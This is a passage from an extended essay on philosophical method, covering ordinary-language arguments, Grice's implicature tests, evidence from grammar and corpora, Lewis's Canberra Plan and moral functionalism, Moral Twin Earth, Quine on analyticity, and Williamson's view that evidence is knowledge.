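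Austin thought that Finney had used the words correctly and the judge had not. Finney took the wrong tap, which is a mistake. He would have turned it inadvertently if, say, he had knocked it while reaching for the cold one. The judge also did not specify whether the possible accident was turning the tap or Watkins's death. Austin warned against asking whether "it" was a mistake or an accident when a mistake has resulted in an accident. In *Shooting a donkey*, Rudrum (2013) applied the distinction between mistakes and accidents to Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake, and concluded that the story both challenges and vindicates Austin.

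In the same lecture, Austin made the more ambitious claim that adverbs such as "intentionally" are in order only when something about the action is unusual. If I sit down in my chair in the usual way, he said, it will not do to say that I sat in it intentionally, or that I did not. If he is right, philosophers who ask of every action whether it was voluntary or involuntary are often asking a question that has no proper answer. But "it will not do to say" could mean that the sentence is false, neither true nor false, or only strange to say.

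### The paradigm-case argument

Some philosophers tried to prove much more from ordinary usage than Austin did. In a 1942 paper, Norman Malcolm, an American follower of Wittgenstein, imagined how G. E. Moore would reply to the sceptical thesis that nobody ever knows for certain that any statement about material things is true. Moore would be sitting in a room, seeing and touching the chairs. He would say that it is absurd to suggest we only believe there are chairs here, and that this is just the kind of situation people call "knowing for certain".

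The paradigm-case argument turns this reply into a general refutation:

1. People learn an expression such as "know for certain" from standard examples.
2. Those examples show what the expression means.
3. So the expression correctly applies to at least those examples.
4. So anyone who says that it never applies to anything is wrong.

Philosophers used the same reasoning to defend free will. People learn the phrase "of his own free will" from examples such as a man who marries the woman he loves when nobody is pressing him to. They concluded that some people act of their own free will, whatever physics may discover.

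The third step does not follow from the second. Villagers might learn the word "witch" by having certain old women pointed out to them, and they might all agree about who is a witch. There would still be no witches, because "witch" means a woman with magical powers, and the women have none. A word's standard examples can fail to meet a condition that is part of its meaning. The sceptic claims that this is true of "certain", because certainty requires evidence that rules out every possibility of error, and we lack such evidence even about the chairs. The sceptic may be wrong about what certainty requires, but the example of the chairs does not show this.

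The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Malcolm's critics, such as Roderick Chisholm, misread him. On its interpretation, Malcolm meant only that "know for certain" has an established use in such situations, not that people speak truly when they use it. But then a sceptic can accept this and still maintain that the established use consists of false statements.

Malcolm replied that if the sceptic is right, ordinary claims to certainty are *necessarily* false, and so self-contradictory. He thought that no ordinary expression could be self-contradictory, because nobody would use a self-contradictory expression to describe anything. But people can use a contradictory description for years without noticing, as mathematicians did with sets until Russell found his paradox.

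The paradigm case argument against scepticism would work for a word whose standard examples settle what it applies to. If a waltz is any dance relevantly like the dances people call waltzes, nobody can discover that there have never been any waltzes. The sceptic disputes, among other things, whether "know" is like "waltz". Ordinary usage is still defeasible evidence against scepticism. If almost everything competent speakers say with a common word is false, the sceptic should explain how they all went wrong and why the error does so little harm.

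### True but odd to say

Paul Grice, another Oxford philosopher, raised a different difficulty for arguments from usage. *The Causal Theory of Perception* (Grice 1961) starts from a dispute about sense-data, the private appearances that, according to some philosophers, a person is always aware of when perceiving something. These philosophers defined sense-data using sentences such as "It looks red to me", and they needed such a sentence to be true whenever someone sees a red thing in the normal way.

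Their opponents, Austin among them, pointed out that people do not talk like this. Someone standing in front of a British pillar box in good light says "That's red". They say "It looks red to me" only if somebody doubts or denies that the thing is red, or might do so, which Grice called the "doubt-or-denial" condition. The opponents concluded that when this condition does not hold, "It looks red to me" is neither true nor false. If so, the definition of sense-data fails for nearly all ordinary perception.

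Grice replied that the sentence might be true but misleading. To decide between these views, he distinguished several ways in which a speaker can imply something without stating it. "Smith has left off beating his wife" implies that he used to beat her. A speaker cannot intelligibly add "but I do not mean to imply that he has been beating her", so the implication is not *cancellable*. "She was poor but she was honest" implies a contrast between poverty and honesty. Replacing "but" with "and" removes the contrast and leaves the stated facts the same. Grice called such an implication *detachable*, and traced this one to the meaning of "but". Another of his examples is a tutor's report on a philosophy student that reads, in full, "Jones has beautiful handwriting and his English is grammatical." Any reader will gather that Jones is no good at philosophy, yet the report would be just as true if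 he were brilliant at it.

The cancellation test applies to "It looks red to me" as follows.

1. Identify what the sentence seems to imply. Here, it is that there is some reason to doubt or deny that the thing is red.
2. Add a clause that withdraws the implication. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives, the speaker adds that he is not suggesting any grounds for doubt or denial.
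3. Ask whether the speaker has contradicted himself or taken back the original statement. He has not. "It looks red to me, and I don't mean that there is any doubt about it" is fussy but intelligible, unlike the remark about Smith and his wife.
4. Conclude that the suggestion of doubt is not part of what the sentence means. The sentence can therefore be true of the pillar box in good light.

Grice's later lectures gave a general explanation of why this is so odd to say. People in a conversation normally expect each other to cooperate, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as the purpose requires. "It looks red to me" gives less information than "It's red", so a hearer looks for a reason why the speaker chose the weaker sentence, and the obvious one is doubt. Grice called this kind of suggestion a *conversational implicature*. If a driver says she is low on petrol and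 her passenger mentions a station around the corner, she will infer that he thinks it is open, though he has not said so. He can add, without contradicting himself, that he does not know whether it is open.

Grice's argument shows that one popular objection to sense-data fails, but it does not show that sense-data exist. It also weakens Austin's claim about adverbs. "He sat down intentionally, and nobody is suggesting otherwise" seems true, so perhaps ordinary sitting is intentional and just not worth remarking on. After Grice, anyone arguing from "we would never say that" to "that is not true" first had to rule out a conversational explanation.

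The test is less informative when cancellation fails. "I know the shop is open, but it may be closed" sounds just as bad if the speaker adds "and I don't mean to suggest that the matter is unsettled". A contradiction would explain this. However, "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds equally bad, and its two halves could easily both be true. It sounds bad because anyone who states something presents themselves as believing it, and no extra clause can undo that. The shop sentence could sound bad for the same kind of reason, so its oddity is evidence that knowledge excludes all risk of error, but weaker evidence than a contradiction would be.

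### Evidence from grammar

Philosophers still argue from facts about language. In the blog post *Is Natural Language Philosophically Relevant?*, Stanley treats such facts as evidence that avoids many of the familiar worries about intuitions. Language can reveal distinctions that explicit theories hide. His example is Hannah Arendt's distinction between labour and work, which she supported by observing that every European language has two unrelated words for what people now regard as one activity. He says philosophers today are more likely to appeal to grammar than to the history of words. In the discussion below the post, he worried that surveys might discredit judgments about cases, but said that framing effects do not matter in studying syntax.

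One argument of this kind concerns degrees. A person can be very tall, or taller than someone else, and can regret a remark very much. But "Ann knows very much that the shop is open" is not English, and "Ann knows that the shop is open more than Ben does" is strained at best. In "She knows full well that it's open", "full well" adds emphasis rather than marking a degree, since we don't say that someone knows *moderately* well that a shop is open. Stanley has used facts like these against contextualists who hold that the standard for "knowing" shifts with the conversation, as the standard for "tall" shifts between jockeys and basketball players. The evidence undermines the comparison with "tall" but does not refute contextualism, because "here" and "now" also shift with context and do not come in degrees.

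Another argument, by Stanley and Timothy Williamson, opposes Ryle's view that knowing how to do something is not a kind of knowing that something is so. Ryle's view seems to fit common sense, since one can read every book about swimming and still sink. But Stanley and Williamson noticed that "John knows how to vote" has much the same grammatical structure as "John knows why to vote Democratic", and knowing why is plainly a matter of knowing that certain things are so. By analogy, knowing how to vote is knowing, of some way of voting, that it is a way to vote. Stanley thinks the study of language can overturn common sense here, as a scientific theory might.

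The philosopher and linguist Friederike Moltmann interprets the same words differently. In *Philosophical and Linguistic Intuitions and the Core-Periphery Distinction* (2024), she takes the difference between "know that" and "know how" to reflect the difference between theoretical and practical knowledge. This inference looks weak as it stands, because "know that" also differs from "know why", and few people would call knowing why a separate kind of knowledge. But the argument from syntax also has limits. French speakers say "il sait nager", literally "he knows to swim", with no word for "how", so a likeness that is obvious in English may not hold in other languages. And nobody has shown that two states of mind must be alike because people report them in sentences of the same form.

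Stanley concedes part of this, saying that an argument from grammar is only as strong as the theoretical support for its grammatical claims. One reader of the post made the related criticism that everyday judgments about language are not the only evidence even for a theory of language, though many philosophers treat them as if they were. Judgments about what sounds right have to be weighed against evidence from experiments, comparisons between languages and the rest of linguistics.

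Moltmann applies the method mainly to metaphysics. Nouns, verbs and tenses seem to carry assumptions about objects, events and time, and she calls the study of these assumptions natural language ontology. She distinguishes a core of language from a periphery, roughly as the Oxford philosophers distinguished ordinary from non-ordinary use, and holds that only the core is evidence for philosophical intuitions.

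Moltmann applies the method to intuitions themselves. People can say that John's intuition is correct, or that he and Joe share the intuition that knowledge requires truth, but it sounds wrong to say that John's mental state is true. She concludes that intuitions are not mental states but belong, with claims and decisions, to a category of their own. One could equally conclude that the noun "intuition" has two meanings, just as "belief" can mean either a state of John's or what John believes. In that case, her evidence is about the word "intuition" and doesn't settle what happens in a reader who considers Gettier's story.

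Facts of this sort are evidence about how speakers conceive of the world, and drawing conclusions about the world itself takes a further argument. Commenting on Stanley's post, another reader blamed much confusion in the philosophy of time on the fact that English sentences need tensed verbs. Lutz (2009), in *Ideal Language Philosophy and Experiments on Intuitions*, describes a tradition that went further. Its leading figure, Rudolf Carnap, thought that philosophers should replace inexact ordinary concepts with exact and fruitful ones. Zoologists did this with "fish", which once meant roughly any animal living in water. They restricted it to cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, which excluded whales. Lutz notes that both sides thought they differed only in degree, since Carnap too began by describing the ordinary concept.

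### Searching large collections of text

Ryle's philosopher consults a skill with words, but today anyone can also search a corpus, a large collection of text that people wrote or spoke for other purposes. Tallant and Andow, in *English language and philosophy*, argue that such searches can test philosophical analyses. If competent speakers in many different contexts regularly described people as knowing things for which they had no justification, that would count against the theory that knowledge requires justification. But Tallant and Andow deny that one can simply infer what a concept is from how people use the word. If one could, a community that called whales fish could never discover its mistake.

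Tallant has used a corpus of physics articles to examine a claim about the word "intuition". James Ladyman and Don Ross had dismissed appeals to intuition in metaphysics and argued, without collecting evidence of usage, that physicists use the word for something quite different, a trained ability to see how a theory probably applies to a problem. Tallant found "intuitive" or a related word in about 9% of articles from several leading journals between 2001 and 2010, and sorted a sample by what the writers meant. He concluded that the contrast was much less clear than Ladyman and Ross had assumed.

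Corpora are a poor guide to what people would refuse to say, which Austin thought was often the more revealing evidence. If a phrase never appears, it may be contradictory, or true but pointless, or nobody may have had occasion to use it. If a search found "it looks red to me" only where speakers had doubts, it would confirm the observation that Grice's opponents began with, but it would not settle his question of whether the doubt is part of what the phrase means. The texts may also come from an unrepresentative group of people, and the same problem affects language models.

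### Words without a point

Avner Baz, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, uses ordinary language to attack the whole practice of asking for verdicts on cases. Philosophers assume that anyone who understands English can answer "Does Smith know?" from the story and the meanings of the words. Baz argues that this is not enough, because understanding what someone says requires seeing the point of saying it, which depends on the speaker's interests and commitments. If a colleague asks "Does Ann know that the meeting has moved?", she may be deciding whether to ring Ann, and a wrong answer will have consequences. When a philosopher asks whether Smith knows, no one has a practical use for the answer. Baz concludes that the question lacks the conditions it needs to have a clear sense.

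Baz finds support in a study of how children learn the word "know". The psychologists Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman followed ten children between the ages of one and a half and six, and left out conversational phrases such as "you know what?". The children used "know" for beliefs they felt were justified, assumed were true, or held with more conviction than those they described with "think". Later they also used it for successful actions and correct statements. Baz takes this to show that learners do not pick up one pattern that they could apply to any story.

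Paul Irikefe replies that people often understand each other even when the normal conditions for using a word are missing. When Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop speaks of a "nice derangement of epitaphs", for example, audiences realise that she means an arrangement of epithets. Irikefe concludes that understanding a language is a general skill, like driving, that people can extend to new situations without rules. A good chess player can see what an opponent's move threatens without caring why the opponent made it. Irikefe also argues that something does depend on the philosopher's question, since whole theories and research programmes have been accepted or rejected because of verdicts on cases. Finally, he argues that the children's uses of "know" have something in common, because they imply that knowing is a kind of success.

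The example of Mrs Malaprop does not quite answer the objection, because she has an obvious point to make and the audience uses it to work out her meaning. The comparison with chess is better. Readers of Gettier's story do not seem puzzled about what he is asking, and they can give reasons for their answers, which would be surprising if his question had no clear sense.

A weaker version of Baz's objection still holds. One reader may take "Does Smith know?" to ask whether Smith is right, and another to ask whether he would be a good person to consult about the job. They might give opposite answers without disagreeing about knowledge, but a survey that recorded only "yes" or "no" would count this as a disagreement. Following Austin's advice, we can add detail to the story, including who is asking and why, and see whether the disagreement remains.

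## Conceptual truisms as evidence

The truism that only truths can be known rules out theories on which people can know falsehoods, but it is compatible with many others. David Lewis worked out how to combine many truisms into a definition. A philosopher using his method collects the truisms about a subject, joins them into one statement, and identifies the subject with whatever makes that statement true. Frank Jackson and others in Canberra later applied the method so widely that philosophers now call it the Canberra Plan.

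### The detective's story

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduced the method with a murder story. A detective explains to the assembled company how Mr Body died. X, Y and Z conspired to kill him. Seventeen years ago X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night at 11:17, Y set a time bomb in the attic. Seventeen minutes later X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room, and just as the bomb went off X fired three shots into the study.

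The detective uses the names "X", "Y" and "Z" without explaining them, and the listeners have never met them in this use. Lewis calls these names T-terms, because a theory introduces them, and calls the words the listeners already understood O-terms. By the end, the listeners know what the names mean, because X is whoever did what the story ascribes to X. Suppose they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis stressed that they deduce this, rather than adopt it as a hypothesis because it is simple.

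The general method is as follows.

1. Write the whole theory as one sentence, the *postulate*, in which t1 to tn are the new terms: T(t1, …, tn).
2. Replace each new term with a variable: T(x1, …, xn). Any things that make this true, taken in order, *realise* the theory, as Plum, Peacock and Mustard realise the detective's.
3. Add "there are", to get the *Ramsey sentence*, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey: ∃x1 … ∃xn T(x1, …, xn). It is true if at least one sequence of things realises the theory.
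4. Define each new term by its place in the only sequence that does so. For the first term: t1 = the y1 such that ∃y2 … ∃yn ∀x1 … ∀xn [T(x1, …, xn) ↔ (x1 = y1 & … & xn = yn)].

In words, t1 names the first member of the one sequence that realises T. None of the new terms appears on the right-hand side, so the definition is not circular, even if the theory explains X partly by what X did with Y. If nothing realises the theory, its terms name nothing. Lewis (1970), *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the example of "phlogiston", the chemists' name for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. The word still has a meaning, as "Santa Claus" does, because we know what it would name if the theory were true.

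Lewis then treated common-sense psychology as a theory of this kind. Its platitudes relate mental states to what happens to people, to other mental states and to what people do. Examples are that injuries tend to cause pain and that people in pain tend to try to stop it. Lewis included only what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, because the meanings of words are common knowledge in the same way. On this account, pain is whatever state has the role the platitudes describe. If physiologists find that a certain neural state has that role, it follows that pain is that state.

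Lewis admitted that nobody ever introduced the word "pain" in this way. The story is a myth, but he thought it a good one if mental words mean what they would mean had it been true. He called the claim that they do a testable hypothesis about meaning and said that he had not tested it. As evidence he offered the "strong odor of analyticity" about the platitudes, meaning that they seem true just because of what the words mean.

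### How a platitude can be false

Suppose the detective got one detail wrong, and Y really went up to the attic at 11:37. Then nobody fits the story exactly, but X is still Plum. On Lewis's rule, the names refer to whatever comes nearest to realising the theory, as long as it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near.

For everyday words he built this tolerance into the postulate. He formed a cluster of the platitudes, which is true if most of them are, instead of joining them all with "and". With three platitudes A, B and C, the cluster is "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)". If these are the platitudes about pain, a state can fail to fit one of them and still be pain. So no single platitude about pain is true by meaning, only the claim that either there is no such thing as pain or most of the platitudes about it are true. Even this claim is hard to accept, because if scientists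 found that most of our platitudes about pain were false, few people would conclude that their toothaches had never existed.

Some platitudes may also matter more than others. Lewis considered making it compulsory that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are. Because the mental terms apply together or not at all, a man whose states broke this rule would have no beliefs, pains or other mental states. Lewis did not endorse the rule, but the example shows how much depends on which platitudes are compulsory, and the platitudes themselves don't settle that. "What is known is true" looks compulsory, but "If you know something, you can say how you know it" does not. We learn this by judging a case, since someone who has forgotten where she learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia still knows that it is.

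Choosing the platitudes is also difficult. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, describes "epiphenomenal" truisms, which people readily assert, perhaps because of religion or popular science, but which hardly guide how they apply the word. For instance, many people would say that the mind is separate from the body, but they decide whether a friend is in pain by looking at the friend's face. Robinson proposes instead to observe how people apply and withhold a word and reconstruct the theory from that, which makes truisms depend on the evidence of usage.

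### Morality

Jackson applied the method to ethics in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, start from folk morality, the moral opinions of ordinary people, and sort its platitudes by what they connect:

- Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones. Killing is typically wrong.
- Internal role clauses connect moral words with each other. Doing what is best is always permissible.
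- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Let T(x1, …, xn) be folk morality with each moral word replaced by its own variable, and let xi be the variable that replaces "rightness". Then y is right if and only if ∃x1 … ∃xn [y has xi & T(x1, …, xn)]. To be right is to have the property that plays the role of rightness in folk morality.

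Jackson and Pettit's main argument is that this explains how philosophers argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, object that it allows punishing the innocent, that it forbids ever doing less than the best, and that nobody could live by it. Each objection concerns one kind of clause. If utilitarians could explain away all of them, the debate would be over ("game over", as Jackson and Pettit put it). They think it would end there because the clauses give "right" its meaning. But the clauses might only be our best evidence about rightness. A doctor also stops arguing about a diagnosis once it accounts for every symptom, even though the symptoms don't define the disease.

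Folk morality is also inconsistent, and people disagree about it. Jackson therefore applied the formula to *mature* folk morality, the theory people would reach after enough debate and critical reflection. Robinson replies that people might converge on something bogus, for example after a century of effective propaganda. Jackson must then appeal to how their views *should* develop, so he needs an account of good moral reasoning that ordinary people are already committed to. Jackson and Pettit accept some revision, noting that after physicists split the atom, people relaxed the claim that atoms cannot be split and went on believing in atoms.

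### Truth

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright argues that any property that satisfies the platitudes about truth is a kind of truth, so the platitudes can be used to test candidates. They include the claims that to assert something is to present it as true, that a statement can be justified without being true and true without being justified, and that the statement that P is true if and only if P.

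One candidate is being *warranted*, that is, having good enough evidence behind it. The last platitude is enough to exclude this.

1. P is true if and only if P.
2. So P is not true if and only if not-P.
3. Applying the platitude to not-P, not-P is true if and only if not-P.
4. So not-P is true if and only if P is not true.

If truth were warrant, then not-P would be warranted whenever P was not warranted. But nobody has any evidence about whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, so neither the claim that he did nor the claim that he did not is warranted.

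Wright's better candidate is *superassertibility*. A statement is superassertible if people could obtain evidence that warrants it, and that evidence would still warrant it however closely they examined it and however much more they learned. Truth about comedy may be nothing more than superassertibility, since it is hard to believe that a joke could be funny if nobody could ever find it funny. This is much less plausible for truths about Caesar's sneeze, which may have left no trace. Wright concluded that truth could be different properties in different subjects. On Lewis's definition, by contrast, if two properties both fitted the platitudes, that would be a reason to say that "truth" names nothing.

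### When more than one thing fits

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), called the difficulty of multiple fits the permutation problem and illustrated it with colours. It is a platitude that red things look red to normal people in normal light, and the same goes for orange and yellow. It is also a platitude that orange lies between red and yellow. When variables replace the colour words, these platitudes say only that x1 things look x1, x2 things look x2 and x3 things look x3 to normal people in normal light, and that x2 lies between x1 and x3. The method has removed the words that held all the information distinguishing red from yellow, so red, orange and yellow fit the variables, but so do yellow, orange and red, and yellow, green and blue.

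An obvious remedy is to add that blood is red and the sky is blue. These pass Lewis's test, since everyone knows them. But a person could surely master the word "red" without learning the colour of blood, in which case "blood is red" is a widely known fact and not part of what "red" means.

In ethics the input clauses play the role that "blood is red" plays for colour, and the question is whether people share enough of them. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that if a folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it, several things may satisfy it. Lewis had noted the same trade-off for scientific theories, where a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations but more likely to have none. He thought scientists could reasonably hope for a unique fit. Physicists can add measurements until only one candidate is left,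 but moral philosophers have nothing comparable.

On Lewis's definition, such a failure would mean that "wrong" names nothing and that it is not true that killing for fun is wrong. Jackson and Pettit's 2023 formula has no uniqueness condition, but that creates a different problem. Suppose that two sequences satisfy folk morality, one in which the right acts are those that produce the most happiness and another in which they are those that obey certain rules. The formula would count an act that obeys the rules but produces less happiness as both right and wrong.

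A more promising response is to count a moral claim as true if it holds in every sequence that fits. The claim that killing for fun is wrong would then be true, while some disputed claims would be neither true nor false. Jackson and Pettit themselves allow that there may be "a degree of indeterminacy" in ethics. Another response draws on Lewis's later idea of reference magnets, on which words tend to refer to the more basic features of the world when usage leaves their reference open. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, finds a related use of this idea tempting but does not commit to it.

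### Moral Twin Earth

The same platitudes can also be true of different things in different places. In Hilary Putnam's original Twin Earth story, the rivers of a distant planet contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. If a visitor from Earth says "that isn't water" and a resident says that it is, they do not disagree, because their words name different liquids.

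Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, used the story to argue against naturalists, who hold that moral properties are natural properties. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) sets out the argument against a theory on which "right" refers to whatever property regulates people's praise and blame. If that property on Earth is producing the most happiness, then "right" refers to it here. On Moral Twin Earth people use "right" just as we do, to praise acts and to decide what to do, but a different property regulates their praise, say obedience to certain rules. When an Earthling calls an act right and a resident calls it wrong, both statements can be true on this theory. Yet they seem to disagree about morality, whereas the two speakers did not disagree about water.

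Horgan and Timmons first aimed the argument at a causal theory of this kind, but Freiman notes in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that it also threatens theories like Jackson's. If reflection led to a different mature folk morality on each planet, "right" would have a different definition on each. In *Moral Kombat*'s example, Sonya says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano, who is from another world, says that they are not. On the naturalist's account, Kano has not denied what Sonya said.

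Some naturalists accept this result. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several critics recommend concluding, against our intuitions, that the speakers do not disagree. Jørn Sønderholm tried to show that the intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended the argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The dispute is about how much weight to give a judgment about an imaginary planet, and here the judgment concerns meaning, on which speakers have some claim to authority.

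Other philosophers accept that the disagreement is real but deny that it requires a shared meaning. People who argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete may agree on every fact about the horse and differ only over how to use "athlete", and their argument can still matter to them. Robinson imagines two people arguing about voluntary euthanasia. One holds that human life is sacrosanct and the other that well-being and autonomy come first, and each describes their view as part of their concept of what is right. Robinson calls this a quasi-disagreement. Their claims may be logically compatible, since each uses "right" for something different, but their dispute is clearly unlike one over whether a divan is a sofa. He adds that in such cases it can be pointless to ask who is correct, because there is no neutral standpoint from which to answer.

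This seems the best reply for a defender of the platitudes, but anyone who gives it must abandon the hope that the platitudes identify one property as rightness. Jackson and Pettit say that every account of moral language faces the same risk, because whether two people mean the same by a word is always an empirical question. That is true, but if the platitudes give moral words their meaning, people who differ over enough platitudes mean different things by those words. In 1994 Smith thought that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently must be mistaken about their own concepts, but by 2024 he allowed that "folk moral thinking is more diverse than I imagined". He now looks for the basis of moral concepts in the nature of agents.

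### Quine's doubts about truth by meaning

Lewis's method relies on the idea that some statements are *analytic*, or true because of what their words mean. W. V. O. Quine attacked this idea in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so Quine asked what makes two expressions synonyms. Applying to the same things is not enough, because every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, but "creature with a heart" does not mean "creature with kidneys". We could add that synonyms *necessarily* apply to the same things, but Quine thought that only someone who already understood "analytic" could understand "necessarily" in this sense.

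He also argued that people test their beliefs together rather than one at a time. When a prediction fails, they can keep any statement by changing enough others, and they can also give up any statement. Some physicists, for example, had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by dropping the logical law that every statement is either true or false.

Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements must exist, because people who have learned it from a few examples apply it to new ones in the same way. If a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe him, but we know what it would be like for him to be right. If he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he isn't joking or using the word oddly, we don't know what he is saying. This answers the charge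 that the word "analytic" is senseless. But Quine can still explain the difference by saying that we believe more firmly that a three-year-old isn't an adult than that a three-year-old can't understand Russell's theory.

Rudolf Carnap had admitted that he had no satisfactory account of analyticity for theoretical terms, according to *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, and he hoped that the Ramsey sentence would help him give one. As Lewis describes it, Carnap split a theory into two parts. The first, the Ramsey sentence, implies everything that the theory implies about the world in the old vocabulary. The second is the conditional that if anything realises the theory, then the things that the new terms name do. This conditional implies nothing in the old vocabulary except truths of logic, so it looks like a pure statement of meaning.

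The division works well for the detective, since we know exactly which sentences introduced "X". But nobody introduced "know" or "right" by asserting a theory. Before dividing our beliefs about knowledge in Carnap's way, we would have to decide which of them belong to the theory that gives "know" its meaning and which are merely believed by everyone. Quine doubted this distinction.

### Peter and Stephen

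A philosopher could reject the idea that truisms are true by virtue of their meaning and still hold that anyone who understands a truism must accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an account by Kirk Ludwig on which an intuition is a belief formed solely from competence with the concepts involved. On some views of competence, such beliefs could never be false. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argued against any such link between understanding and acceptance, using a truism as basic as "Every vixen is a vixen".

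Peter believes that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He has also read on the internet that there are no foxes and never have been, and that the British secret service planted all the evidence for them. He concludes that there are no vixens and that "Every vixen is a vixen" is therefore false.

Stephen accepts that there are foxes, but vagueness troubles him. Some remote ancestors of today's foxes were borderline cases, neither clearly vixens nor clearly not. He holds that a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false, and that an "if" statement lacks a truth value when both its halves do. So on his view, "if it is a vixen, it is a vixen" is not true of one of those ancestors, and neither is the general statement "every vixen is a vixen" true, so he refuses to accept it.

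Both men learned English in the normal way, and both use "every" and "vixen" without trouble in nearly all conversations. Williamson argues that they understand the sentence and are wrong about it. If they had private meanings for "every", they would not be contradicting ordinary English speakers, but both they and those speakers think they are. Someone need not be gullible, as Peter is, to reject an apparent truism. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee argued against *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q", and nobody supposed that he didn't understand "if".

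A defender could say that Peter and Stephen still feel inclined to accept the sentence, but their theories override the inclination. That may be true of many dissenters, but years of holding a theory could remove the inclination, and it would be strange if the dissenters then no longer understood a common English word.

Despite the example, understanding requires some agreement, because someone who rejected almost everything that others say with "every" would not be using the word as they do. Understanding may therefore be rather like Lewis's cluster, in that a speaker has to accept many ordinary claims but no particular one. In that case, no single truism is guaranteed to be accepted by everyone who understands it, still less to be true.

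### Truisms without a guarantee

A truism can be a datum without this guarantee. On Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's account of data, it is enough that inquirers have good reason to believe it before they start theorising. We have plenty of reason to believe that only truths can be known, since people take back a claim to know something when it turns out to be false, and they consult those who know in order to learn how things are. Williamson himself counts known facts as evidence, and doesn't require understanding alone to certify them.

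A truism that people also follow when they apply a word is better supported than one they merely repeat. How much dissent counts against a truism depends on the reasons for it. Peter's dissent gives us almost no reason to doubt that every vixen is a vixen, because it rests on a conspiracy theory. McGee gave an argument against modus ponens, so those who accept the rule have to find the mistake in his argument or restrict the rule. Truisms can also turn out to be false, and philosophers have abandoned some that once seemed certain.

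Lewis's formula is still useful for stating what a set of platitudes jointly requires. But which platitudes belong in T depends on evidence about usage and cases, so the formula cannot serve as an independent check on that evidence. A philosopher who holds that people can know falsehoods may fully understand the word "know", but she still has to explain away the evidence that they cannot.

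## The view that the evidence is facts and arguments, not intuitions

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything the person knows, and he does not think that philosophers reason from intuitions. If readers of Gettier's story know that someone in Smith's position would lack knowledge, that fact is evidence against the justified-true-belief theory. It also seems to them that Smith lacks knowledge, but this is a fact about the readers, and Gettier's argument does not need it.

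Defenders of intuition can accept much of this, since they too usually take Gettier's premise to be about Smith. They disagree with Williamson about what entitles readers to the premise. Huemer thinks it is the fact that the premise seems true, while Williamson thinks it is the everyday ability to tell who knows what, which people use to judge, for example, whether a colleague knows that a meeting has moved. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, describes so-called intuitions as applications of our ordinary capacities for judgment.

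### The retreat to how things seem

Suppose a defender of the justified-true-belief theory insists that Smith does know. Williamson thinks it would be a mistake for opponents to retreat from "he doesn't know" to "it seems to most of us that he doesn't" in order to find evidence both sides accept. The retreat assumes that a claim can be evidence only if everyone in the dispute could agree that it is, a principle he calls evidence neutrality.

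The retreat also helps the sceptic. If the evidence is only that Smith seems not to know, the critic of the theory needs a further reason to think that he doesn't know, and a sceptic about such judgments will deny that there is one. Psychologists might explain the appearance entirely by readers' habits of thought, as Harman proposed for the verdict on the surgeon, and nothing about knowledge would follow. The retreat also doesn't provide evidence that everyone accepts, because people dispute psychological claims too, including the claim that there are such states as intuitions. Geologists don't restate their evidence as evidence about how landscapes look to them just because some metaphysicians say that there are no mountains, only particles arranged in mountain shapes.

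Williamson accepts that, on this view, evidence in philosophy is "always liable to be contested". Two philosophers may disagree about a case with no neutral way to settle which of them knows the answer and which only seems to. This is hardest to accept for the one who is wrong. She may have thought just as carefully as her opponent, yet her verdict gives her no evidence against his theory, because nobody can know something false.

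Defenders of intuition can keep most of their view even if evidence is knowledge. People can know that something seems true to them, so by Williamson's standard that fact can be part of their evidence. *Evidence and Intuition* (2012) argues more generally that philosophers can treat intuitions as crucial evidence and still identify evidence with knowledge. Williamson would presumably answer that the fact that something seems true is weak evidence, and that a philosopher who knows the answer has better evidence.

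In a recent book, Williamson himself uses "data" for something that, unlike evidence in his sense, can be false. Readers discussed the change in October 2025 under a blog post by the philosopher Brian Leiter (Leiter's *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*). One commenter thought that Williamson avoided contradicting his earlier attack on psychological evidence only by drawing a distinction with no real role in science or everyday life. Another saw no inconsistency. A third pointed out that a sceptic who could not call our *evidence* unreliable can now call our *data* unreliable. The third comment seems right. Philosophers do need a word for verdicts that they take seriously before anyone has established whether they are true, but anyone who uses the word has to ask how often those verdicts are true.

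### Gettier's argument in symbols

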